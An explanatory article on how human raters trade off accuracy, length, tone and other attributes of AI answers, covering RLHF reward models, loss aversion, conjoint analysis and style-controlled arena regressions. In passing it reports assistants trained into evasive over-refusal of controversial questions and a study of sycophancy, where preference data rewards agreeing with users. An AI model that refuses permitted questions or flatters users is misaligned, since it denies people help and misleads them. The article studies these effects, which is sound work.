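# How human raters weigh the attributes of AI outputs, and whether bad outcomes count for more than good ones

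## What does it mean for a rater to trade off the attributes of an AI output?

Companies train AI assistants partly on the judgements of raters, people who score AI outputs or choose between them. A rater reads several answers to the same request and marks which is best. The answers tend to differ in several attributes, such as accuracy, length, warmth and care about safety. The values an attribute can take (two sentences or six, right or wrong) are its levels. Few answers are best on every attribute, so a rater usually has to accept less of one attribute to get more of another. Over many choices, these trade-offs imply a weight for each attribute, which is how much a change in it affects the rater's overall judgement. Training passes those weights on to the assistant, including any tendency of raters to punish a flaw more than they reward a merit of the same size.

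Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A gives the correct date, 9 November 1989, in two sentences. Answer B gives the same date in a friendlier tone and adds four sentences of background, but one of them dates the start of construction to 1962 instead of August 1961.

A rater who prefers A has counted the wrong year as worse than the loss of the background and the warmth. A rater who prefers B has made the opposite judgement. Either way the choice establishes an inequality and nothing more. For the rater who took A:

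cost of the wrong year > value of the background + value of the tone

To measure how much of one attribute a rater will give up for a unit of another, a researcher has to keep changing a pair of answers, for example by adding background or making the tone warmer, until the rater can hardly choose between them. The rater then values the two answers about equally, and the differences between them give the trade-off rate. Conjoint analysis does this systematically and reports a part-worth for each level of an attribute, which is the amount that level adds to or subtracts from an answer's estimated value.

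All this assumes that the rater noticed the mistake. A rater who does not know when construction began sees two answers that both seem accurate, one of them fuller, so a vote for B is not evidence of how much they value accuracy. Raters may also respond to properties that nobody asked them about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 people score answers from 21 language models in late 2023, and told the models to use 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the scores. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed those scores and found that length, formatting and refusal language were still associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the attributes on the questionnaire.

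### From one choice to a trained model

Developers usually use such choices to train an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which was used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output, and records of this kind are called preference data.

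The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs. In the standard design, which *Generative Reward Models* (2024) also describes, this is a language model with an added layer that outputs one score for a whole answer. In the last step, the assistant wrote answers to prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters supplied no scores at this stage, so any weight they had put on a wrong date reached the assistant only through the reward model.

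Training practice has changed since 2022. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now treats RLHF as one component of later-stage training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that replace human raters. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

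Training data can lose part of a rater's judgment. Anthropic's early raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert points out, training reduced this to chosen and rejected. A rater who found A marginally better is therefore recorded the same way as one who thought B's error was disgraceful. The chosen answer may also be poor, since it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that including strength of preference in the feedback produced models that people liked better and that scored higher on preference benchmarks. Kirk and colleagues had raters score answers from 1 to 100 on a slider, partly because rankings can be derived from scores but not the reverse. They concede that a slider adds noise and makes one person's scores harder to compare with another's.

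With only chosen and rejected answers to go on, a reward model needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by the two statisticians of that name:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as likely as possible.

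Suppose the background adds 1 to B's score, the friendly tone adds 0.5, and the wrong year subtracts 2.5. B then scores 1 point lower than A, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The other 27% of choices may come from raters with different weights, or from the same raters paying less attention; the formula does not distinguish between the two. Raters often disagree in this work. The raters who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

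The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so zero has no special meaning and the model has no boundary between good and bad outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, but this was a normalisation before the last training step and carried no information about what raters expected.

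The score is also a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what has to fit into it: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, plus the rater's culture and the interface. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the belief that preferences can be measured back through Bentham's hedonic calculus to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. They warn that assumptions a field inherits this way can become blind spots.

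### Four reasons to prefer A

The claim that raters weight bad more than good can mean any of four things. Each can lead a rater to choose A, so we cannot tell from the choice alone which of them explains it.

The rater may put a larger weight on one attribute. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that on most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. But raters were to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Under that guidance B could well beat A, since getting a date about the Berlin Wall wrong by a year does little harm to a curious reader. An error of the same size in an answer about a loan application would be harder to excuse.

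However large such a weight is, it applies equally in both directions. If the wrong year lowers B's score by 2.5, correcting it raises the score by the same amount. The rater favours accuracy over detail, which is different from caring more about avoiding losses than making gains. Developers can also change a weight of this kind by changing the instructions. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had asked for the reverse priority, with helpfulness first. Raters' weights can greatly affect how the assistant behaves. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training a harmless assistant, reports that in the same group's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation.

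Loss aversion, by contrast, depends on whether a rater sees an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some standard, called the reference point. It means that value falls more steeply below that point than it rises above it. The ratio of the two slopes is λ. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) lists the theory's reference point, diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion as separate principles, and they need to be kept separate here too.

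Let λ be 2, so that a correct date is worth 1.25 as a gain and its absence is a loss of 2.5. B's background and warm tone are extras that count as a gain of 1.5. A rater who expects every date to be right sees B's error as a loss of 2.5 and picks A. Another rater has identical tastes but has spent the morning with an assistant that gets one date wrong in every answer. This rater expects an error like B's, so A's correct date is a gain of only 1.25 and the rater picks B, a reversal that no fixed weight on accuracy can produce.

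Reading order could also change which answer wins. If raters use the first answer they read as the reference point, and loss aversion also applies to background and warmth, then A wins when it comes first. When B comes first, switching to A would gain 1.25 in accuracy but lose 3 in background and warmth, so B wins.

Diminishing returns, where each further improvement adds less than the one before, can look much like loss aversion, though they need no reference point. Suppose the value of background is half the square root of the number of sentences, which makes B's four sentences worth 1, as before. Cutting three of them would lower the value by 0.5, while adding three would raise it by only 0.32, so the loss looks about one and a half times as heavy as the gain. Smaller changes distinguish the two explanations. Under diminishing returns, cutting one sentence loses 0.13 and adding one gains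 0.12, and the ratio of loss to gain approaches 1 as the changes shrink. For a loss-averse rater whose reference point is B's present length, the ratio stays near λ however small the change.

The curve also changes how much background B needs to win. If every sentence of background were worth 0.25, eight sentences and the friendly tone would make up for the wrong year. On the square-root curve, B needs sixteen sentences just to tie. A researcher who tested only answers of ordinary length might conclude that no amount of detail could make up for a wrong date.

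That conclusion would be correct for a rater who applies a veto, where one serious flaw rules an answer out whatever its merits. B then loses however much background it gives. Ouyang and colleagues came close to such a rule when they had raters judge continuations of rude or explicit text. If all the outputs were plausible, raters were to put differences in toxicity ahead of differences in plausibility, even where the slightly more toxic output read slightly better. The requirement that outputs be plausible matters because a useless answer can pass a veto. An assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, as *Constitutional AI* observes, and a reply about the Berlin Wall that contains no dates would pass a veto on wrong dates.

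A strict veto also conflicts with the usual justification for a single score. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that someone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of one number. One of these conditions, continuity, roughly requires that a person accept some tiny risk of a very bad outcome to get a better one. A rater who refuses any risk of a wrong date, whatever the output's other merits, violates it. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem and argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in practice.

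A trainer who knows only that raters chose A therefore has several possible models of their choice, and would adjust something different under each one.

| Why the rater chose A | Model that can represent it | What a trainer could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Larger weight on accuracy | A sum with one weight per attribute | The weight, or the instructions to raters |
| Loss aversion | A value function with a reference point and a steeper slope below it | The standard that raters compare against, or the extra steepness |
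| Diminishing returns | A curve for each attribute in place of a straight line | The shape of the curve, with data from short and long answers alike |
| Veto | A separate check outside the sum | Which flaws trigger the check, and how serious they must be |

Picking the wrong row causes practical problems. Suppose raters hold a veto on wrong dates and the trainer fits a sum anyway. If no flawed answer in the preference data has many merits, a weight of 2.5 on the error may fit the choices well. Reinforcement learning then favors whatever scores highest, and an answer with a wrong date and 3 points of charm and background outscores A, although the raters would have rejected it. A fixed weight also becomes outdated if the raters are loss-averse, because they come to expect correct dates as assistants improve. An error that used to forfeit a gain of 1.25 then counts as a loss of 2.5. Where returns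 diminish, a linear score still adds 0.25 for every extra sentence, so training keeps lengthening answers well past the point where raters see much benefit.

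## How does conjoint analysis measure the weight of each attribute?

In conjoint analysis, respondents compare products that a researcher has assembled attribute by attribute, without having to say what mattered to them. The idea comes from mathematical psychology, and market researchers popularized it in the 1970s. In the usual version, respondents see two or more products side by side and pick one. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) calls this choice-based conjoint and treats "discrete choice experiment" as another name for it.

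For the Berlin Wall question, a conjoint study would add the combinations missing from answers A and B, such as a friendly answer with no background and no error, and record how raters' choices change from pair to pair.

### Designing the study

The researcher first chooses the attributes and their levels. For example, a study might use three attributes with two levels each: accuracy (no errors or one factual error), detail (plain or with one added passage) and tone (neutral or friendly). Brauner's software allows at most six attributes, because with more than six, respondents tire quickly and the study needs many more respondents. For *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) started with 24 attributes of a medical consultation. They had 414 people repeatedly mark the most and least important of four attributes,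 then kept six for the conjoint study. An attribute dropped at this stage may still influence people's choices, but the study won't measure its weight.

A profile is one combination of levels. Three attributes with two levels each give eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, few enough to use them all. Six two-level attributes give 64 profiles and 2,016 pairs, so Angermayr and colleagues selected 24 pairs and gave each person eight of them. Software can select the pairs. Brauner's program starts from a random design, changes one level at a time and keeps any change that improves D-efficiency, a measure of how precisely the study will estimate all the part-worths together.

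A good design shows each level of an attribute about equally often, and combines it about equally often with each level of the other attributes. If every detailed answer had an error and no plain one did, no analysis could separate a dislike of errors from a dislike of detail. Most pairs should also make the rater give up one desirable quality to get another. When one answer is accurate, detailed and friendly and the other is none of these, the rater's choice is almost no evidence of how they trade one attribute against another.

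The researcher then writes an answer to fit each profile and shows raters the pairs, varying which answer comes first. Raters usually have to pick one answer from each pair, even if they would rather reject both.

### From choices to part-worths

The standard statistical model is the conditional logit. It rests on random utility theory, which *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a discrete choice experiment on ethical principles for AI, traces to the economist Daniel McFadden. Each option has some value to the person choosing, the researcher cannot observe that value directly, and the person takes the option with the most. The researcher splits the value U of answer j into a part V that depends on its attributes and a random remainder ε:

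U_j = V_j + ε_j, where V_j = β₁x_j1 + β₂x_j2 + … + β_K x_jK

Here x_jk is the amount of attribute k in answer j (1 if it contains the error, say, and 0 if not), and β_k is the part-worth. The remainder covers lapses of attention and everything else the listed attributes leave out. If it follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, independently for each answer, then the chance of a rater picking answer j out of M answers is:

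P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_M)]

With two answers, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(V_A − V_B), except that each score is now a sum over attributes that the researcher set. Software then finds the part-worths that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a study scores a plain, neutral, correct answer at 0 and estimates part-worths of −1.5 for one factual error, +0.5 for each step of added detail and +0.3 for a friendly tone. These numbers are invented for illustration.

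| Answer with the higher score | Answer with the lower score | Difference in score | Raters choosing the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One error, otherwise identical | 1.5 | 82% |
| One step more detail | Otherwise identical | 0.5 | 62% |
| Friendly | Neutral, otherwise identical | 0.3 | 57% |
| Plain, neutral, correct | Detailed, friendly, one error | 0.7 | 67% |

When two answers differ only in the error, raters choose the correct one 82% of the time. The odds are about 4.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.5, so the error has a part-worth of −1.5. The flawed, detailed, friendly answer scores −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.7, and the plain correct answer scores 0, so raters choose the plain correct answer 67% of the time.

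Dividing one part-worth by another gives the trade-off rate between two attributes. Here the rate is three (1.5 / 0.5), so an answer with one error and three extra passages would tie with a correct answer with no extra passages. If each extra passage adds less value than the one before, offsetting an error would take more than three. To check this, the researcher has to include answers with two and three extra passages and estimate a separate part-worth for each level.

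Trade-off rates are easier to compare between studies than part-worths, because part-worths shrink when raters choose more erratically. Raters with the same tastes but twice the random variation would produce part-worths of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.15. They would choose the plain correct answer only 59% of the time, but an error would still cancel out three steps of detail. If price is one of the attributes, another attribute's trade-off rate against price is the raters' willingness to pay for it. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Sun, 2025) included service cost for this purpose, along with response accuracy and four other attributes.

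None of this shows whether raters are loss-averse, which takes a design that also varies the reference point.

Researchers often also report an attribute's importance, which is the gap between the part-worths of its best and worst levels as a share of the total of these gaps across all attributes. In a trial of Brauner's software, 55 people chose between pictures of care robots. Medium-sized robots had a part-worth of +0.83 and small ones −0.48, and this gap of 1.31 made size the most important attribute, at 41%. These percentages depend heavily on which levels the researcher picked. With the invented numbers, accuracy has an importance of 65% if detail varies by one step and 45% if it varies by three, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

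### Average effects in political science

Political scientists mostly report a different quantity, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level ℓ₀ to another level ℓ:

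AMCE(ℓ, ℓ₀) = E[ Ȳ(ℓ, A₋ⱼ) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A₋ⱼ) ]

Ȳ is the chance that people choose the profile, averaged over respondents and competing profiles. A₋ⱼ stands for the profile's other attributes, and the expectation E averages over their mix. With the invented part-worths, and all levels equally common, an error lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points, and a step of detail raises it by 10.

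The AMCE is easy to explain. When levels are assigned independently at random, the difference between two averages estimates it, without the need to fit a logistic curve. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, mainly reports the averages themselves, called marginal means. In the invented study, the marginal means would be 34.5% for flawed answers and 65.5% for correct ones.

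The drawback of an AMCE is that it depends on the mix of profiles in the study. If none of the answers contained errors, the same increase in detail would add 12 points instead of 10, because raters would no longer decide so many pairs on errors. AMCEs from a study in which half the answers were wrong therefore can't be assumed to apply unchanged to an assistant that rarely gets facts wrong.

### Raters who differ, and attributes that interact

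A single set of part-worths describes an average rater, who may not match any actual rater. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, 2026), 191 caregivers rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. Some welcomed the sympathetic language, while others thought it insincere. A part-worth of +0.3 for friendliness could be the average of similarly divided opinions.

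The mixed logit deals with this through random coefficients. Each rater i has their own part-worths β_i, drawn from a distribution whose mean and spread the researcher estimates:

P(all of rater i's choices) = ∫ [ P(choice 1 | β) × P(choice 2 | β) × … ] f(β) dβ

Software approximates the integral by averaging over many simulated draws of β. Suppose the part-worth of a friendly tone is normally distributed across raters, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 38% of raters dislike the friendly tone. The method needs several choices from each rater, because one surprising choice could reflect either an unusual taste or a slip. Trade-off rates also become harder to average, because some raters will have a weight on detail close to zero and would need a nearly unlimited amount of detail to make up for an error. A median rate is therefore more informative than a mean.

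Attributes can also interact, meaning that the value of one depends on the level of another. In the sum so far, a friendly tone is worth 0.3 whether the answer is right or wrong. A researcher can let that value vary by adding interaction terms. Suppose detail and friendliness add nothing once an answer contains an error. Interaction terms of −0.5 and −0.3 then cancel their part-worths, the flawed answer scores −1.5, and the plain correct one wins 82% of the time instead of 67%. If an error were a strict veto, the figure would be nearly 100%. If raters never chose a flawed answer over a correct one, no finite part-worth would fit best, and the software would return a huge number or a warning.

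Leaving some profiles out of a design can make interactions impossible to detect. Suppose the three attributes are error, detail and tone, and a researcher uses only four of the eight profiles, placing the error in the answer that is good on both detail and tone and in the answer that is good on neither. Each level appears twice and each pair of attributes is balanced, but the effect of an error can't be separated from the interaction between detail and tone, however many raters take part. To tell whether an attribute acts as a veto or only has a heavy weight, researchers have to include the combinations for which the two predictions differ.

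### Why text is harder than a table

A researcher can change the price in a table of phones without changing the screen size, but changing one attribute of a written answer often changes others. For instance, B's error, the wrong year for the start of construction, was in the background, so an answer with no background couldn't include it. Moving the error to the date the Wall fell would make it far more serious. For a fair comparison, the error has to be in a sentence that every profile contains.

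Tone has a similar problem. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) kept the facts constant by having a chatbot rewrite its own neutral answers in a warm style. But the warm versions were also longer, because they added an opening compliment, emojis and a closing offer of further help. Chen and colleagues found that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so some of the apparent value of warmth in such a comparison could come from length.

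Researchers can try to subtract this effect. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), participants rated original replies and rewrites of them in a more receptive style, on a seven-point scale of quality. The analysis then fitted a line:

change in rating = α + β × change in number of words

The intercept α estimates how much a rewrite would gain if its length stayed the same. For model-written replies, it was 0.14 points, compared with 0.13 without the length correction, so length explained essentially none of the gain. This correction is weaker than deliberately varying length, because rewrites that grew longer may also differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

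In Huang's study, tone, length and density of information changed together across four styles of answer (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic), so comparing the styles can't show how much each attribute matters. Huang also related satisfaction to the caregivers' ratings of each answer on eight dimensions. This can show which impressions go together with satisfaction, but someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on every dimension.

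Researchers also have to check that raters perceive the levels as intended, which is called a manipulation check. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how warm the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, the warm version averaged 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, so the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a fairly warm one. A colder baseline might have produced larger effects. Checks can also reveal inattention. In the wider survey from which Angermayr and colleagues took their chatbot data, the researchers excluded 387 of the 1,440 participants because they could not correctly say which kind of healthcare provider they had been told to evaluate.

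It is most important to check whether raters noticed errors, because they can miss them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants answered questions while viewing a language model's output. The predicted share of right answers was 81% when the output was correct and of medium length, but between about 25% and 54%, depending on length, when the output was wrong. This suggests that many participants did not spot the error.

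When some raters miss an error, its estimated part-worth moves closer to zero. Suppose raters who notice an error choose the correct answer 82% of the time, as in the invented study, but only half of them notice. The others choose at random between two otherwise identical answers. Overall, raters then choose the correct answer 66% of the time, which corresponds to a part-worth of −0.66 instead of −1.5. An error now seems as bad as losing 1.3 steps of detail instead of three, although the raters who notice it mind it as much as before.

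If a researcher marks an error in an answer so that every rater sees it, the study measures how much raters mind a mistake they know about. Leaving the error unmarked measures how much a mistake lowers raters' preference for an answer in practice, which is closer to what a reward model learns from ordinary preference data. Asking raters whether they saw a mistake would connect the two measurements, but it is best to ask after the last pair, because asking earlier will prompt them to look for errors in the remaining pairs.

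### Designed experiments on AI answers

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) describes a July 2024 study on a large campus in Bangalore that set medical accuracy against what patients expect. Patients in India may expect antibiotics for a viral infection, for example, because doctors often prescribe them even though they don't help. The researchers wrote pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in a pair asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended the treatment in the guidelines and the other recommended a customary treatment that departs from them. For each illness, 100 adults said which chatbot's advice they would accept.

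Of the participants, 54% preferred the customary treatment in at least two of the three comparisons. Raghunath and colleagues describe this as a majority rejecting guideline advice, but it was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. Preferences also differed by education. Among participants with a degree, 64% mostly preferred the guideline chatbot, compared with 28% of those who had not studied beyond grade 12.

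Only two of the 100 participants preferred the guideline chatbot because antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections. This does not mean that the participants put little weight on accuracy, since many of the others thought the prescription was the competent answer and advice to rest was no treatment at all. The recommendation also affected their other judgments. Participants described the customary chatbot as smarter, more human and more empathetic, although the two transcripts were otherwise equivalent. A researcher who used those impressions to measure tone would have recorded a difference that was not in the text.

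With a second group of 100, the researchers added a short explanation to the guideline advice, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. This time, 85% preferred the guideline chatbot, which suggests that many people in the first group cared about accuracy but were missing a fact. However, the explanation also made the answer longer, and one participant said it showed that the chatbot was educated. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random. Because each comparison changed only the treatment or its explanation, we cannot calculate a trade-off rate from the study, such as how much extra warmth or detail would have made up for unwelcome advice.

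Yazan and colleagues varied two attributes of a chatbot's answers, warmth and correctness. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer on the screen, and could check other sources. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and participants were randomly assigned to the warm or the neutral version. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it (a log-odds increase of 0.72, p = .030).

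The researchers conclude that warmth makes people rely more on a chatbot that is wrong. But the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost the same when the chatbot was right (0.66), and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). Warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. To show that warmth matters more for wrong answers, the researchers would have to estimate the interaction between warmth and correctness, which their combined model of agreement doesn't include. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the share of questions that participants got right when the chatbot was wrong.

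This experiment measured agreement rather than preference, so 0.72 is not a part-worth, but the result is still relevant to conjoint studies. If a warm tone makes raters more likely to believe an answer, they may miss more of its errors, and part of the measured value of warmth would then come from hiding them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a conjoint design. In this preregistered experiment, each participant saw eight types of answer to factual questions, which varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included sources. But participants rated one answer at a time rather than choosing between two.

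No published study seems to have had raters choose between written assistant answers that vary independently in accuracy, detail and tone, and then estimated part-worths from the choices. Many discrete choice experiments are about AI, but they tend to have people choose between descriptions of a service. *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, studied preferences for counselling services. Health technology alone has enough of these experiments for a systematic review, *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

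Of the conjoint studies, the one by Angermayr and colleagues comes closest to testing how an assistant communicates. In it, 268 people each made eight choices between mental-health chatbots, and most wanted one that listens reflectively and can assess several symptoms. But participants read lists of features rather than conversations, and someone can pick a chatbot with "high accuracy" from a list without having to find a wrong date in a paragraph. Reynolds, Popova and colleagues (2025) add in *Discrete choice experiments* that people interpret verbal descriptions differently and have to imagine what is being described. They recommend stimuli that resemble what they represent, and describe an earlier experiment in which people saw real messages urging smokers to quit and picked the most and least helpful of several. The messages varied on five attributes, such as topic and whether they included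 an image.

Researchers have rarely done this with long texts, partly because of the cost, which language models have lowered. In Brauner's program, the researcher writes a base prompt, the program adds the attribute levels of each profile, and a language model writes a matching passage of three to five sentences. The researcher can also have some attributes control the style of the text instead of its content, as a study of tone would require. Brauner tested the program on people only with pictures, and it has no automatic check that a text fits its profile, so a model told to write a detailed answer with one error might well include two.

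The program also produces only one text per profile, so any odd phrase in it affects every rater who sees that profile, and adding more raters will not average this out. Brauner suggests generating several texts for each profile and showing them at random. The analysis can then separate the effect of an attribute from the effect of the wording.

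## What do the choices in existing preference data reward?

Developers and public voting sites have already collected hundreds of thousands of choices between AI answers. Nobody assembled these answers attribute by attribute, but researchers can still estimate weights from them. They measure how the two answers in each pair differ, then regress the choice on the differences:

P(A over B) = σ(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β_K d_K)

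Here d_k is how much more of attribute k answer A has than answer B, and β_k is the attribute's weight. For the Berlin Wall pair, researchers would record that B is longer and friendlier and has one more error. They can count words with a script and ask a language model to compare the answers' tone or truthfulness.

Because β_k is a fixed weight, it is the same for gains and losses. To find out whether flaws count for more than merits, a researcher has to enter the two as separate terms, as some regressions on types of error do.

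### Attributes that come in bundles

In existing preference data, unlike in a conjoint study, the researcher doesn't control which answers contain errors, and errors are often correlated with other attributes. Suppose the part-worths are the invented ones from before, −1.5 for an error and +0.5 for a step of detail, and the researcher measures detail but not accuracy. If a more capable model wrote the detailed answers, perhaps 10% of them contain an error, compared with 40% of the plain ones. Raters then choose the detailed answer 69% of the time, and the estimated part-worth of detail is 0.82 instead of 0.5. If the error rates are reversed, because longer answers leave more room for mistakes, raters choose the detailed answer 51% of the time and the estimate falls to 0.04.

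The raters have the same tastes in both cases. Collecting more votes would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Measuring accuracy would solve this problem, but the researcher can't know whether some other unmeasured attribute is also distorting the estimate. Random assignment protects against attributes nobody thought of because it spreads them evenly across the levels, except for any introduced by a level's wording.

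Scale AI, a data-labelling company, asked users of its chat application to choose between pairs of answers, and found that they preferred answers that took longer to load (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). The company suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that an unmeasured attribute could explain the result.

A regression can also control for too much. Including background makes a response longer, so an estimate that holds length constant omits part of the value raters place on background.

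### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study why assistants tell users what they want to hear. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Claude 2 suggested attributes, which the researchers merged into 24. GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair was more truthful, funnier, more concise, closer to the user's stated beliefs, and so on. The answer with more of an attribute got +1, the one with less got −1, and ties got 0.

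The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in data it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (roughly 72%). No single attribute moved an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 points from an even 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The main result for agreement combines agreement with stated beliefs and with implied ones, because the regression could not separate them well. This gives agreement an advantage over the attributes it is ranked against. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

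To test for hidden attributes, Sharma and colleagues removed measured attributes from the regression and re-estimated the weights of the rest. The weights changed, but the overall pattern held. This gives some reassurance about a missing attribute that resembles the 24, but little about one that doesn't. The labels could also be wrong, since "truthful" means that GPT-4 judged an answer truthful. If a false answer convinced both GPT-4 and the rater, the regression would count it as a case of truth being rewarded.

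### Length and formatting, from 2024 to 2026

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the group behind the site, ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model that had one strength for each. In 2024 it wanted to know how much of a model's rank came from long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) therefore added four style terms, an adjustment known as style control:

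P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The s terms are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between the answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each difference is relative to the total:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. LMSYS then rescaled each measure so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference in the data. A few months earlier, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had similarly corrected an AI judge's choices by predicting what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long.

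Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one. None of the formatting coefficients was above 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so these higher coefficients included some of the effect of length.

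Including the models' strengths also controls for the possibility that better models write longer answers. But it can't control for differences between answers from the same model. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and five levels of tone, as labelled by a language model, to the regression. Without adjustment for anything else, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the regression, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043 in either direction, less than a fifth of the coefficient for length. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena, now called Arena, attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

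Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimates in *RSI Arena*. They had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, and collected votes on the assistants at a conference and online. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and trained it further before a second round of voting. The regressions used 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second.

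| Difference between the answers | LMSYS, August 2024 | LMArena, April 2025 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 (95% interval) | Huang and colleagues, round 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
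| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The length coefficient seems to more than double between the two rounds, but the samples are small. The first interval includes zero, and both include the 2024 value of 0.249. The change is 0.225, with a standard error of roughly 0.13 calculated from the intervals, so it could well be chance. The drop in the coefficient for bold text could well be chance too. Length, lists and bold text tend to appear together, and a regression on about a thousand votes can't reliably separate their effects.

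The result for lists is firmer, since both intervals lie well above the 2024 value. These voters may have liked lists more than Chatbot Arena's visitors did, or the answers with lists may have been better in other ways. The units also differ between datasets, because one unit is a typical difference between answers in that dataset. The same coefficient can therefore stand for a larger gap in length where answers vary more in length.

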